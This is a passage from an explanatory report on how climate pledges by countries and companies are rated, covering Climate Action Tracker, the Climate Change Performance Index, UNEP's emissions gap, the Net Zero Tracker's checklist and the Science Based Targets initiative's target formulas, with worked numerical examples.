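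This can happen even when a government is honest. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and expects emissions to grow with its economy at 4% a year. In ten years it would emit 148 million tonnes, so it pledges to emit 15% less than that, or 126 million. If growth turns out to be 2%, emissions will reach only 122 million tonnes, and the country will beat its target because its economy grew more slowly than expected.

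An independent forecast, such as Climate Action Tracker's projections of emissions under current policies, reduces the problem because its makers don't benefit from a high estimate. It may also be wrong.

### Paying more is not always doing more

Aldy and Pizer also consider prices and costs. A carbon price shows how much a government is willing to make polluters pay for another tonne, but its effect also depends on which emitters it covers. A tax of $50 a tonne that exempts heavy industry may cut emissions less than a $30 tax on everybody.

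Cost as a share of national income covers more of what a country gives up, but it also counts waste as effort. Suppose two countries with the same GDP each cut emissions by 50 million tonnes. One uses a carbon tax, and its cuts cost an average of $20 a tonne, or $1 billion in total. The other subsidises an expensive fuel at $100 a tonne and spends $5 billion. By this measure, the second country has made five times the effort for the same climate benefit.

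These costs don't appear in national accounts, so researchers estimate them with economic models. *Transparency, Policy Surveillance, and the Comparison of Mitigation Efforts* reviews results from four global models and notes that most such work assumes a country cuts emissions through one cost-effective carbon price across its whole economy. Real governments tend to use a mix of other policies. If that mix is less efficient than a single carbon price, the models will underestimate what countries are spending.

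Even perfect cost figures would not show who is doing enough. In their working paper, Pizer, Aldy and Akimoto don't presume that every country should have the same score, because countries differ in wealth and in responsibility for past emissions. They expect each country to apply its own values when judging the others. They aim to give everyone the same data to argue about, which is a more modest goal than rating countries.

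### The same limit, different verdicts

The Climate Change Performance Index has ranked countries every year since 2005, according to *The Climate Change Performance Index 2026* by Germanwatch, a German environmental group. The newest edition covers 64 countries and the EU. It leaves the first three places empty because no country does well enough in every category to earn a "very high" rating overall, so the highest-ranked country, Denmark, is in fourth place.

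The index measures a broader set of things than Climate Action Tracker does. CCPI describes the weights in its 2026 edition as 40% for greenhouse gas emissions and 20% each for renewable energy, energy use and climate policy. In each category except policy, it looks at:

- the current level
- the recent trend
- whether the current level is compatible with keeping warming well below 2 °C
- whether the country's 2030 target is

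If these four count equally within each category, 2030 targets make up only a fifth of the total score. Most of the rest concerns what countries have already done. On more than half of the indicators, a country's score also depends on how it compares with other countries. According to CCPI, warming would still be dangerous if every country matched the frontrunners. Leaving the top three places empty is a simple way to keep readers from assuming that the highest-ranked countries are doing enough.

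The *Climate Change Performance Index* (2026) rates Denmark "very high" for emissions and renewables, "high" for policy and "medium" for energy use. The country has cut its emissions by over 25% in five years. Yet Denmark shares a joint climate plan with the other EU members, and the EU fails Climate Action Tracker's test for 2035 targets. Only two countries have passed that test. The two results don't really conflict, because the index rewards Denmark's record, energy system and national policies, while the Tracker checks whether the EU's joint target is below a 1.5 °C pathway.

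A third rater, CVF-V20, is a group of countries especially vulnerable to climate change, and it sounds much more positive. Its *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown* presents the Traffic Light Assessment, which finds that most parties to the Paris Agreement are doing their fair share to limit warming to 1.5 °C.

The assessment calculates each country's fair share from its responsibility for past emissions and its capability to act, then compares that share with the country's 2030 target. A target is rated green if it fits the average of two groups of 1.5 °C scenarios, which may include a temporary overshoot. It is rated yellow if it fits only scenarios that are likely to stay below 2 °C, and any weaker target is rated red.

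Most countries can pass this test while the world fails because the assessment counts countries rather than tonnes of emissions. Nearly all the poorest countries pass. The countries that fail, which include nearly all of the G20 major economies, are responsible for most of the pollution to date. The CCPI is similarly harsh on the G20. Its latest edition rated ten members "very low", according to Basu (2026) in *COP31*.

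Poor countries' good ratings also depend on grading them only on fairness. Climate Action Tracker gave Ethiopia top marks for fairness too, but gave its conditional target a low grade. A traffic-light rating has only one grade, so it can't also show that Ethiopia needs help from abroad to cut its emissions further.

### The ethics inside the numbers

A rater who grades fairness has to take sides on moral questions, and readers may not see this from the score. Is a country responsible for what it emitted in 1950, when few people knew about global warming? Should a rich country where cutting emissions is expensive do more than a slightly less rich country where it is cheap? Should a country be allowed to emit more because it has always emitted a lot?

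CVF-V20 acknowledges that it uses one equity framework among many, and its online tool lets users change some of the settings. CVF-V20 reports that counting responsibility from 1950 instead of 1990, or measuring capability by human development instead of GDP, makes only a marginal difference. But these are variations on one idea of fairness, so they don't show what would happen under a different one, such as equal costs relative to GDP. CVF-V20 is also a group of vulnerable countries, and vulnerable countries pass under its method.

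Climate Action Tracker avoids choosing one principle by building its fair share range from many studies. But suppose a country may emit 20 million tonnes under a principle of past responsibility and 80 million under one of equal cost. A target of 50 million is in the middle of the range, but it isn't fair under either principle. A mixture isn't neutral either, because somebody decided which studies to include, how to sort them and how much weight to give each category.

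The best reply to this critique is probably that a range at least shows readers how much the experts disagree, and a single framework would hide more. Some conclusions also hold under most choices of principle. If a wealthy country's target is above nearly every published estimate of its fair share, its government can't easily blame a poor rating on the rater's ethics. The critique is strongest for targets in the middle of the range, where a small change in the weights could change the grade.

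A benchmark that starts from current emissions can give a larger allowance to a country that delayed cutting them. Suppose two similar countries each emitted 100 million tonnes in 2010. By 2025, one has cut its emissions to 60 million tonnes and the other still emits 100 million. If a rater asks both for a 45% cut from 2025 levels by 2035, the country that acted early may emit 33 million tonnes and the one that delayed may emit 55 million.

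Some versions of equality have the same flaw, because they make emissions per person equal only at the end of the period. Suppose people in a rich country emit 16 tonnes each a year and people in a poor country emit 2, and the rich country has 25 years to come down to 2 tonnes in a straight line. Over that period it may emit 225 tonnes per person, against 50 in the poor country.

This criticism also applies to Climate Action Tracker's modelled domestic pathways, since they start from each country's real emissions in 2015. The tracker's defence is that these pathways are supposed to describe what a country could feasibly do at home, and that it grades fair shares separately. That defence works as long as people don't treat the domestic pathway as a measure of fairness.

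### Measuring the shortfall for the whole world

A rater can avoid most disputes about fair shares by grading all countries together, as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. To calculate the emissions gap, analysts estimate what global emissions would be in a future year if governments fully carried out their climate plans, then subtract the emissions in a scenario that meets the temperature goal.

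The 2026 Emissions Gap Report came out on 21 October. Governments' plans would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but the most ambitious 1.5 °C scenario still available requires a 45% cut. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's copy of the executive summary, puts world emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes. By its figures, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5 °C scenario and 6 billion above one that stays below 2 °C, assuming governments also carry out their conditional pledges.

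A year earlier, UNEP had put the gaps at 23 billion and 12 billion tonnes, as Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025) reported. The apparent progress since then comes from UNEP replacing its benchmark. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the report, summarised the result as "A smaller gap but a worse future." The old 1.5 °C scenario assumed deep cuts from 2020, which did not happen. Against it, the gap would now be 25 billion tonnes. The new scenario starts in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8 °C before returning to 1.5 °C by 2100.

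So delay can relax the benchmark for the whole world just as it can for one country. The gap shrank even though the necessary cuts became steeper. The new scenario requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0% a year from 2019 to 2030 under the previous benchmark. It also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the atmosphere this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible.

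The new benchmark also includes judgments about feasibility. Rogelj explains that the modellers limited how quickly countries could build wind, solar, nuclear and other technologies in the near term, based on current trends and planned projects. They also set limits to protect biodiversity and food supplies. These limits are sensible, but the agreed temperature goal does not specify them. A more optimistic modeller could have produced a stricter benchmark and a larger gap.

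Six days after UNEP's report, another UN report put the cut from the latest pledges at 6% by 2035, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). If 6% is a tenth of what the world needs, the required cut is around 60%, not 45%, so the two reports evidently used different benchmarks. On UNEP's numbers, the pledges would achieve between a quarter and a third of the required cut.

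Forecasts of warming agree more closely. Warming could reach 2.8 °C this century under current policies, 2.6 °C if governments deliver all their climate plans, and 2.1 °C if they also meet their net zero targets, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). (IIASA is a research institute in Austria that contributed to UNEP's report.) Climate Action Tracker's November estimates for similar scenarios are all within 0.1 °C of these. Climate Action Tracker notes that UNEP's report uses the Tracker's data from 2025, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be between independent estimates.

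Warming estimates can also change from year to year for reasons other than the pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) lowered the estimate for current policies from 3.1 to 2.8 °C and the estimate for national plans from 2.5–2.8 to 2.3–2.5 °C, but attributed some of the improvement to changes in method. The estimate for national plans went back up in 2026. IIASA attributes the rise to revised data on past emissions and changes in who takes part in the Paris Agreement. The new pledges made a negligible difference.

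### Will they do it?

The emissions gap is calculated as if governments will keep their pledges. Accounting for credibility, or how likely a pledge is to be carried out, can reverse a ranking based on ambition. Suppose one country pledges a 60% cut and has a 30% chance of achieving it, while another pledges 30% and has a 90% chance. If each would still cut emissions by 10% when it misses its target, the expected cuts are 25% and 28%, so the less ambitious pledge is worth slightly more.

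Nobody knows these probabilities, so raters look for signs that a government means to keep its promise. They check whether it has put the target into law, whether it has a plan to meet it, and whether its emissions are already heading in the right direction. The emissions trend matters most for net zero targets, because the politicians who promise net zero by 2050 will have left office long before then.

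Climate Action Tracker's global forecast separates binding long-term targets from those that governments have only announced. A reader who trusts laws but not announcements can use its estimate of 2.1 °C of warming, and one who distrusts all promises about 2050 can use 2.6 °C. This half-degree difference is larger than any disagreement between UNEP and the Tracker about what the pledges would achieve.

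A legal test is easy to apply, but it treats all laws alike. Governments can repeal a law or ignore it, and a legal target may have no serious policies behind it. Raters can add the other two tests, but these require more judgment. Raters have to decide what counts as a plan, and a recession or a mild winter can distort a short trend.

Another approach is to ask local experts. The CCPI's policy category relies on a questionnaire in which around 450 climate and energy experts rate their own countries' policies. They can pick up a change of government long before it appears in emissions data, which lag by a year or more. But experts in countries with strong policies may have higher standards than those in countries with weak ones, which would make the scores harder to compare.

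Argentina shows what such experts can add. It is 60th in the latest CCPI, down from 34th in the 2019 edition. The CCPI reports that President Javier Milei's government denies human-made climate change and has dismantled climate institutions. It also cites a local observatory's finding that nine of the country's ten national climate commitments are off track. Someone who read only Argentina's pledges would know none of this. The credibility of a single government's pledges can also vary. Denmark is on track for its 2030 target of a 70% cut from 1990 levels but needs stronger policies to reach 82% by 2035.

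High credibility can also be a sign that a pledge is unambitious. Rogelj observes that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on track typically have targets that current trends would beat by a wide margin. Rewarding credibility alone would give governments a reason to promise less, so it makes sense to grade credibility only alongside ambition.

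## How does the Net Zero Tracker grade pledges without calculating emissions?

The Net Zero Tracker, run by four research groups, covers promises to reach net zero, the point at which removals of greenhouse gases from the atmosphere balance any remaining emissions. Its staff and volunteers read each pledge and record whether it has the features that a credible pledge should have. They don't need a climate model or a theory of fairness, because they don't estimate how much a pledge would let a country emit or decide how much it ought to emit, as Climate Action Tracker, a separate project, does. This makes the method interesting for AI commitments, where raters have no agreed number to start from.

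### What the coders record

Net Zero Tracker's *Methodology* describes how trained volunteers, called coders, search websites, official documents, press releases and news articles, and fill in a standard set of fields from a codebook. They look for "net zero" and similar terms such as "carbon neutral" and "climate positive". They use only public information, partly to encourage governments and companies to publish more.

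The fields include the target year, any interim target, the emissions covered, the plan, the reporting and the use of carbon credits, which are payments for cuts or removals made elsewhere. The project's website shows some of the results as traffic lights:

| Feature | Green | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Meets all four conditions | Meets one to three | No plan found |
| Progress reports | At least once a year | Less often | None found |
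| Carbon credits | Ruled out | Allowed with conditions | Allowed without conditions, or not specified |
| Gases (governments) | CO2 and at least one other | CO2 only | Not specified |
| Value chain (companies) | All of it | Part of it | None, or not specified |

To get a green light, a plan must include measures for all the emissions the company's target covers, explain how far it will apply each one, estimate how much they will cut emissions over a stated period, and schedule regular reviews.

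A second coder checks every entry. In an earlier version of the database, the two coders agreed in 94% of cases. That suggests the codebook is clear, but some agreement would happen by chance. If two coders each answered "no" to a random 90% of yes-or-no questions, they would agree about 82% of the time. Both coders also rely on what the company has published, so they can agree on a false claim.

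Other researchers have reused the definitions. Climate Policy Radar's *Targets Classifier Methodology* describes a program that detects targets in climate laws and policies. The program was trained on examples that people labelled using categories derived from the codebook. Detecting a target is easier than judging a plan, but coders would otherwise have to do it by hand for thousands of documents.

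### From proposal to law

Coders also record how firmly a government or company has committed itself. Wikirate's *End Target Status* reproduces their instructions, which tell them to choose the highest level that applies:

1. Achieved, with confirmation from outside
2. Achieved, according to the government or company itself
3. In law, including administrative orders with legal force
4. In a policy document or corporate strategy
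5. Declared, for example in a speech or press release, but not yet built into any policy
6. Proposed or under discussion

In 2021, for example, President Bolsonaro announced a 2050 net zero target for Brazil that depended on money from abroad and had no binding policy behind it. Under these instructions, the target would count as a declaration.

The levels are easy to apply, but they don't always match how much a government has done. Nearly every country has to submit an NDC, and the NDC counts as a policy document. So a government can reach the fourth level by adding a sentence about net zero to its NDC, without adopting any policy at home.

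The lowest level also affects the headline numbers. In 2025, 137 national governments had net zero targets, but only 67% of those targets were in law or formal policy. The other 45 or so countries had targets with a weaker formal status or said they had already reached net zero. WRI's *Net Zero Tracker Methodology*, which describes a different database despite its name, has three levels: law, policy document and political pledge. A political pledge must come from a head of state or senior minister, so a target still under discussion wouldn't count.

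### The starting line, applied to Microsoft

The database's annual report adds a pass-or-fail test for regions, cities and companies. Its integrity criteria, a checklist of features a credible pledge should have, draw on recommendations from a UN expert group, the International Organization for Standardization and the UN-backed campaign Race to Zero, which calls its minimum requirements the "starting line".

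The table applies the eight criteria in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues) to Microsoft's January 2020 climate pledge. This is a rough coding for illustration, not the Net Zero Tracker's own entry for Microsoft.

| Criterion | Microsoft's 2020 pledge | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Formally adopted target, not just a proposal | Announced by the company's leaders as its policy | Yes |
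| Net zero by 2050 or earlier | "Carbon negative" by 2030 | Yes |
| Interim target for cutting emissions | Emissions from its own operations and purchased energy near zero by the middle of the decade | Yes |
| Published plan for both the interim and long-term targets | Renewable electricity, electric vehicles, an internal carbon fee and carbon removal | Yes |
| Annual reports on actions and results | Annual sustainability report | Yes |
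| Clear rules for using carbon credits, including any conditions | Will pay for removals, at first mostly from nature and later from technology | Probably |
| Covers all greenhouse gases | The announcement refers to "carbon", so a coder would need to check the company's emissions accounts | Probably |
| Covers scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Covers all three | Yes |

Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, scope 2 from the energy it buys, and scope 3 from the rest of its value chain, including suppliers and customers. Microsoft expected to emit about 16 million tonnes in 2020, of which 12 million were scope 3. If it had left out scope 3, its pledge would have covered only a quarter of its emissions.

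The scope criterion doesn't apply to regions and cities, so they have seven criteria to meet. For fairness, Straub and colleagues also waive the 2050 deadline outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so even a simple checklist involves deciding who should do more.

### How many pledges pass

The 2025 edition used data up to September of that year. It covered national governments, regions in the 25 highest-emitting countries, cities with more than 500,000 people, and companies, mostly from the Forbes list of the 2,000 largest publicly traded companies. The database also includes 100 large private companies, which are not in these figures.

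| | Covered | Have a net zero target | Meet every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 198 | 137 (69%) | Not tested |
| Regions | 712 | 216 (30%) | 14 (6.5% of those with targets) |
| Cities | 1,186 | 337 (28%) | 13 (4%) |
| Companies | 1,987 | 1,245 (63%) | 90 (7%) |

Of the 4,083 governments and companies, 1,935 (47%) had a target. Companies did fairly well on procedural criteria, such as interim targets and annual reports, but worse on what their targets covered and on explaining how they would use carbon credits. Nearly a third of regions' targets covered only CO2, and nearly 60% had no annual progress reports.

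The low pass rates partly reflect the all-or-nothing test. If companies had a 72% chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, and the chances were independent, only 7% would meet all eight. In practice, a company that is careful about one criterion is probably careful about others, so the calculation is only a guide. A 7% pass rate doesn't mean that the other 93% have empty pledges, because a company that meets seven criteria fails in the same way as one that meets none.

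Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (November 2026) found little change in the number of targets, with 1,926 among 4,062 governments and companies, still 47%. The share of companies meeting every criterion rose from 7% to 11%, and the share of corporate targets with a plan rose from 69% to 78%. The new edition refers to seven criteria for companies rather than eight, so the pass rates may not be strictly comparable. Some year-to-year changes can also come from better data collection, especially in languages other than English.

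### Keeping the checklist separate from the benchmark

Climate Action Tracker also has a checklist for national net zero targets. It looks at ten elements in three groups:

- Scope: the target year, the emissions covered, international aviation and shipping, and the use of cuts or removals abroad
- Architecture: legal status, separate targets for cuts and removals, and a process for reviewing the target
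- Transparency: assumptions about carbon removal, planning, and an explanation of why the target is fair

The resulting grade is "acceptable", "average" or "poor". Some of these elements go beyond the Net Zero Tracker's starting line. For instance, separate targets for cuts and removals make it harder for a government to keep burning fossil fuels and rely on forests to absorb the carbon. But a government can do well on the last element by explaining its idea of fairness, even if other countries would reject it.

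This grade doesn't count towards the overall rating, so a government can't make up for a weak 2030 target with a well-written promise about 2050.

Climate Action 100+, a group of more than 600 investors that presses large corporate polluters to cut their emissions, separates the two kinds of grading more explicitly. Its *Climate Action 100 Benchmark 2025 Summary Report* (2025) covers 164 companies. The benchmark breaks broad topics, such as governance, into narrower ones, and those into yes-or-no questions that analysts answer from public information.

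In the 2023 and 2024 editions, these questions made up a "disclosure framework". Other research groups carried out separate "alignment assessments", which compared companies' actions with climate goals. According to Climate Action 100+'s *Methodologies*, the financial think tank Carbon Tracker compared oil and gas companies' possible spending on new projects with several climate scenarios. An oil company could therefore do well for disclosing its investment plans and badly for what it planned to build, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

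Assessing alignment takes more work because analysts need scenarios and investment data for each industry. The 2024 assessments covered 32 oil and gas companies, but only nine steelmakers and five airlines. In 2026, Climate Action 100+ did not update its earlier investment and transition assessments for steel, cement, cars and electric utilities. However, it brought in the World Benchmarking Alliance, another research group, to assess whether companies' total emissions cuts are in line with the Paris Agreement (Climate Action 100+, 2026).

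Companies can also challenge their preliminary disclosure scores. According to Climate Action 100+'s *Frequently Asked Questions*, analysts considered the companies' responses in 2025 and changed scores where relevant. A score based on a checklist is easier to challenge than one based on a model, because a company can point to the page where it published its interim target.

### Passing with a weak target

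The starting line requires an interim target but doesn't specify how large it must be. Suppose two companies each emit 10 million tonnes a year. The first promises a 5% cut by 2030 and net zero by 2050. It publishes a plan and annual reports, covers all its emissions, and says it will use certified credits for 60% of its long-term target. The second promises a 50% cut by 2030 and is already building the equipment to achieve it, but it hasn't said whether it will use credits. Only the first passes, although it plans to emit almost twice as much as the second in 2030.

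Some of the standards behind the checklist are stricter than the checklist itself. Race to Zero's *Interpretation Guide* defines net zero as cutting emissions along science-based pathways and neutralising the rest with "like-for-like removals", such as permanent removal for carbon from fossil fuels. To check this, a coder would have to judge which emissions a company could feasibly eliminate. Checking whether the company has stated its conditions for using credits is much easier, but those conditions can be very lenient.

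A rater could instead require a minimum emissions cut, but would then need a benchmark to set the minimum. The Science Based Targets initiative does this, using formulas to approve company targets. The Net Zero Tracker doesn't claim that its traffic lights can assess targets this way, and warns that a target with many green lights isn't necessarily a good one.

More detailed reviews can find problems that a checklist would miss. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) examined the climate strategies of five carmakers (Ford, General Motors, Stellantis, Toyota and Volkswagen) and found only Stellantis's credible. It also criticised the carmakers for largely ignoring important changes, such as cutting emissions from battery production. But these reviews take expert time, and NewClimate Institute, which also helps run the Net Zero Tracker, reviews far fewer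 companies this way than the Tracker covers.

Grades based on tonnes of emissions can depend on how a company does its accounting. Flexible rules can make its reported emissions vary by a factor of about two, enough to make it look like either a leader or a laggard, according to IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026). Checking whether a company has published a plan avoids this problem.

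The bigger limitation is that the checklist doesn't cover whether pledges are kept. Straub and colleagues state that they assess targets and their robustness, not implementation. Microsoft's pledge would probably have passed in 2020, and nothing in its wording suggested that emissions would rise. But the company later reported that its total emissions had risen by about 29% by 2023, largely because it was building data centres.

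A company can also weaken its pledge and still pass. If it replaces a 50% cut by 2030 with a 20% cut by 2035, it still has an interim target. Straub and colleagues found that in the first half of 2025, the 30 largest food and agriculture companies dropped ten targets with deadlines before 2030 and added none. They also added 15 targets for 2050 and removed three. Some of the abandoned targets may never have been realistic, but the companies were left with fewer near-term promises to keep.

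The Net Zero Tracker has started to look for such changes. In July 2026 it released a dataset that shows how targets have evolved since 2015. Its 2026 stocktake compares old and new versions of the climate targets of the world's 50 largest listed companies, including changes in which emissions the targets cover and promises that have become aspirations. More of these companies seem to be weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them, and most of the targets that were weakened or dropped have changed since 2024.

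## How does the Science Based Targets initiative validate a company's target?

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), unlike the Net Zero Tracker, sets a minimum size for companies' emissions targets. It publishes a standard for these targets and offers validation, an outside check that a target meets the standard before SBTi approves it. CDP, the United Nations Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF started the initiative, according to SBTi's *Sectoral Decarbonization Approach (SDA)* (2015). More than 11,000 companies now have validated targets.

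Companies submit their targets to SBTi voluntarily, whereas Climate Action Tracker grades governments without needing their consent. A company with a weak target can strengthen it and resubmit, so the public mostly sees passes. Validation can therefore improve a target before the company announces it, but a pass doesn't show whether the target barely met the minimum or far exceeded it.

### From a statement of intent to an approved target

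Under version 1 of SBTi's Corporate Net-Zero Standard, first published in 2021, a company goes through these steps:

1. It can publicly promise to set a target, which SBTi calls a commitment. It then has 24 months to submit one.
2. It compiles an inventory of its emissions, including those of its suppliers and customers. It can make its promise while still working on this, according to CFDA's *SBTi How To Guide* (2025), written for the American fashion industry.
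3. It calculates a target with SBTi's tool and sends it in with a submission form.
4. Reviewers compare the target with the published criteria and approve it or explain what is wrong.
5. SBTi lists the approved target on its public dashboard.
6. The company reviews the target at least every five years.

The first step gives companies some credit for committing to set a target. In March 2024 SBTi marked the net zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Walmart and Unilever, as removed because they had not submitted long-term targets by the deadline. Some of them still had approved near-term targets, so a removal didn't mean that a company had given up on cutting emissions. The removals showed readers of the dashboard which commitments had never become targets, and to decide on them SBTi only had to check whether each company had met the deadline.

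Version 2.0, which SBTi published in June 2026, has a longer process. A company registers, gets its board's approval, and submits its target with an emissions inventory and a plan to meet the target. If the target passes, the company agrees to let SBTi publish the details within six months, and it reports its progress every year. After five years, a validator assesses the results. The company must submit its next target no earlier than 24 months before the old one ends and no later than 12 months after.

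SBTi (2026) states in version 2.0 that neither it nor any validator independently verifies companies' emissions data. Larger companies must instead hire an accredited outside firm to provide at least "limited assurance", a lighter check than a full audit. Validators also confirm that a company's plan contains the required elements, but they don't judge its quality.

### Contraction: the same cut for every company

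SBTi has two main formulas for calculating the minimum cut. The simpler one is absolute contraction, in which every company cuts its emissions by the same percentage of their starting level each year:

E(T) = E(B) × [1 − r × (T − B)]

- E(T) is the company's emissions in the target year, T
- E(B) is its emissions in the base year, B
- r is the yearly rate of reduction

In version 1 the standard rate was an annual cut of 4.2% of base-year emissions, which SBTi based on scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C. If a company emitted 1 million tonnes in its base year of 2020 and set a target for 2030, it would have to cut 42,000 tonnes a year, for a total cut of 42% to 580,000 tonnes. A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes would have to get down to 58,000. If each year's cut were instead 4.2% of the previous year's emissions, the total cut would be only 35%.

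This divides the global budget according to how much each company already emits. If the first company emitted ten times as much as the second in 2020, it is still allowed to emit ten times as much in 2030. This approach, usually called grandfathering, favours companies that haven't yet made the easy cuts.

Contraction also makes no allowance for growth. A company that doubles its output has to make the same percentage cut as one that shrinks, even if it grew by taking customers from a more polluting competitor. A shrinking company may meet its target without trying. If every company takes part, total emissions fall by 42% regardless of how the companies differ in size. But a company founded in 2024 had no emissions in 2020, so anything it emits adds to the total.

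Version 1 became harder to apply as 2030 approached, because companies with a base year after 2020 still had to cut the full 42% by then. In an appendix to version 1.3.1, SBTi (2026) explains that this meant cutting 8.4% a year from a 2025 base year and 10.5% from a 2026 one, which it considered far beyond what was technically feasible or necessary for net zero by 2050. The rule was also hard on companies that had made cuts before 2025, since they had to cut another 42% from a lower starting point.

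In April 2026 SBTi changed the calculation. It now divides the total cut a company needs by the number of years left to make it. For a company's own emissions (scope 1), the total is a 90% cut by 2050. For emissions from its purchased energy (scope 2), the total is a 100% cut by 2040, because the scenarios assume that power grids will be clean by then. The annual rate can't fall below 4.2%.

The table shows the effect on a company that emitted 1 million tonnes in 2025 and sets a target for 2030.

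| Source of emissions | Yearly cut, old rule | Allowed in 2030 | Yearly cut, new rule | Allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scope 1 | 8.4% | 580,000 t | 4.2% (raised from 3.6%) | 790,000 t |
| Half scope 1, half scope 2 | 8.4% | 580,000 t | 5.13% | 743,000 t |
| All scope 2 | 8.4% | 580,000 t | 6.67% | 667,000 t |

The new rates are much more realistic, but a company that did nothing between 2020 and 2025 now gets an easier target for 2030 than it would have under the old rule. UNEP's emissions gap shrank for a similar reason when UNEP restarted its 1.5 °C scenario from 2025.

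### Convergence: every company heads for the same intensity

A steelmaker and a law firm can't cut emissions equally fast, so SBTi's other formula, the "sectoral decarbonization approach", treats each industry separately. SBTi's *How to develop a science-based reduction pathway for your sector* (2017) explains that the approach starts from an International Energy Agency scenario, which divides the world's remaining carbon budget among sectors according to how easily each can cut emissions and how much it will grow. Heavy industry therefore gets more time than electricity. The original scenario limited warming to 2 °C, and SBTi has since moved to 1.5 °C pathways.

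The second step divides the sector's budget among companies. It uses emissions intensity, such as tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and assumes that all companies in the sector reach the same intensity by 2050:

CI(y) = d × p(y) × m(y) + SI(2050)

- CI(y) is the company's target intensity in year y
- SI(2050) is the sector's intensity in 2050, according to the scenario
- d is the company's starting distance from that level: CI(b) − SI(2050), where b is the base year
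- p(y) is the share of the sector's journey that remains: [SI(y) − SI(2050)] ÷ [SI(b) − SI(2050)]. It falls from 1 in the base year to 0 in 2050
- m(y) adjusts for market share: [CA(b) ÷ SA(b)] ÷ [CA(y) ÷ SA(y)], where CA is the company's output and SA is the whole sector's

RMI, an American energy research group, points out in its documentation of the method that the last term is inverted. It is the company's old market share divided by its new one, so when the company gains market share, the term falls and the target gets stricter.

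A hypothetical sector has only two steelmakers, each producing 10 million tonnes of steel in 2025. One emits 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the other emits 1.2, so the sector's average is 1.8. Under the scenario, this average must fall to 1.3 in 2030 and 0.2 in 2050, while the sector's output is projected to grow from 20 to 22 million tonnes by 2030. The share of the 2025–2050 reduction in average emissions per tonne that still remains in 2030 is (1.3 − 0.2) ÷ (1.8 − 0.2), or 0.6875.

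If each company keeps half the market, m is 1. The dirtier company's target is 2.2 × 0.6875 + 0.2, or about 1.71. The cleaner company's target is 1.0 × 0.6875 + 0.2, or about 0.89. If the cleaner company instead expects to grow to 60% of the market, its m is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, and the dirtier company's is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25.

| 2030 | Output (million t) | Target intensity | Cut in intensity | Emissions (million t) |
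|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares: dirtier company | 11 | 1.71 | 29% | 18.8 |
| Equal shares: cleaner company | 11 | 0.89 | 26% | 9.8 |
| Shares change: dirtier company | 8.8 | 2.09 | 13% | 18.4 |
| Shares change: cleaner company | 13.2 | 0.77 | 36% | 10.2 |

Total emissions are 28.6 million tonnes in both cases, exactly what the scenario allows (1.3 × 22). The market share term makes the companies' emissions add up to this total, but oddly, it also requires the cleaner company to improve faster when it wins customers and gives its dirtier competitor an easier target.

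The calculation also relies on companies' own forecasts of their output. If both steelmakers forecast equal shares but the dirtier one ends up with 60% of the market, both can hit their intensity targets exactly and the sector will still emit 30.4 million tonnes, 6% too much. Companies have some reason to forecast low, because forecasting a gain in market share makes their targets stricter. If the world uses more steel than in the scenario, an intensity target doesn't limit the extra emissions.

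### What version 2.0 changes

Companies can use version 2.0 from early 2027. They can keep submitting targets under version 1 until the end of 2027, though SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) gives the deadline as 31 January 2028.

| | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First near-term target | 5–10 years | Normally 5 years |
| Starting point | A historical base year | The most recent year with good data |
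| Scopes 1 and 2 | Combined target allowed | Separate targets |
| Scope 3 (the rest of the value chain) | Near-term target if it exceeds 40% of emissions | Near-term target for larger companies |
| Net zero target | Required | Optional |
| Plan for meeting targets | Not required | Required |
| Assurance of emissions data | Not required | Required for larger companies |
| Assessment of results | None | After each five-year cycle |

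Companies could already get near-term targets validated under a separate set of criteria, which version 2.0 replaces, so making net zero optional weakens the requirements less than it seems to.

The new standard divides companies into two categories. Category A includes any company with at least €450 million in revenue or 1,000 employees. It also includes medium-sized companies in high-income countries, such as those whose scope 1 and 2 emissions are at least 10,000 tonnes a year. All other companies are in Category B and don't have to set scope 3 targets or get outside assurance.

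Companies can choose between several kinds of target for each scope. For scope 1, they can cut total emissions in a straight line to almost nothing by 2050, follow a sector's intensity pathway, or set a schedule for replacing their furnaces, vehicles and other assets. The last option suits a company with one huge furnace, which it has to replace all at once rather than by 4% a year. For scope 2, a company can cut emissions or raise the share of its electricity that comes from low-carbon sources.

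A company can meet a target for its share of low-carbon electricity and still use much more high-carbon electricity. If its total electricity use grows by 20% a year, it will be about 2.5 times as high after five years. The company could raise its low-carbon share from 50% to 60% over that time and still use twice as much high-carbon electricity. SBTi therefore requires larger companies that expect their electricity use to grow by more than 20% a year to set a target for their emissions.

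A company has three broad options for scope 3. It can cut the emissions themselves, raise the share of its suppliers or customers that have their own science-based targets, or set narrower targets, such as how much low-carbon steel it will buy. Version 2.0 also lets a company apply to leave emissions from the use of its products out of its near-term target if it shows that none of the methods reasonably fits. The company must still publish a plan and set a long-term target for these emissions.

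### Best efforts

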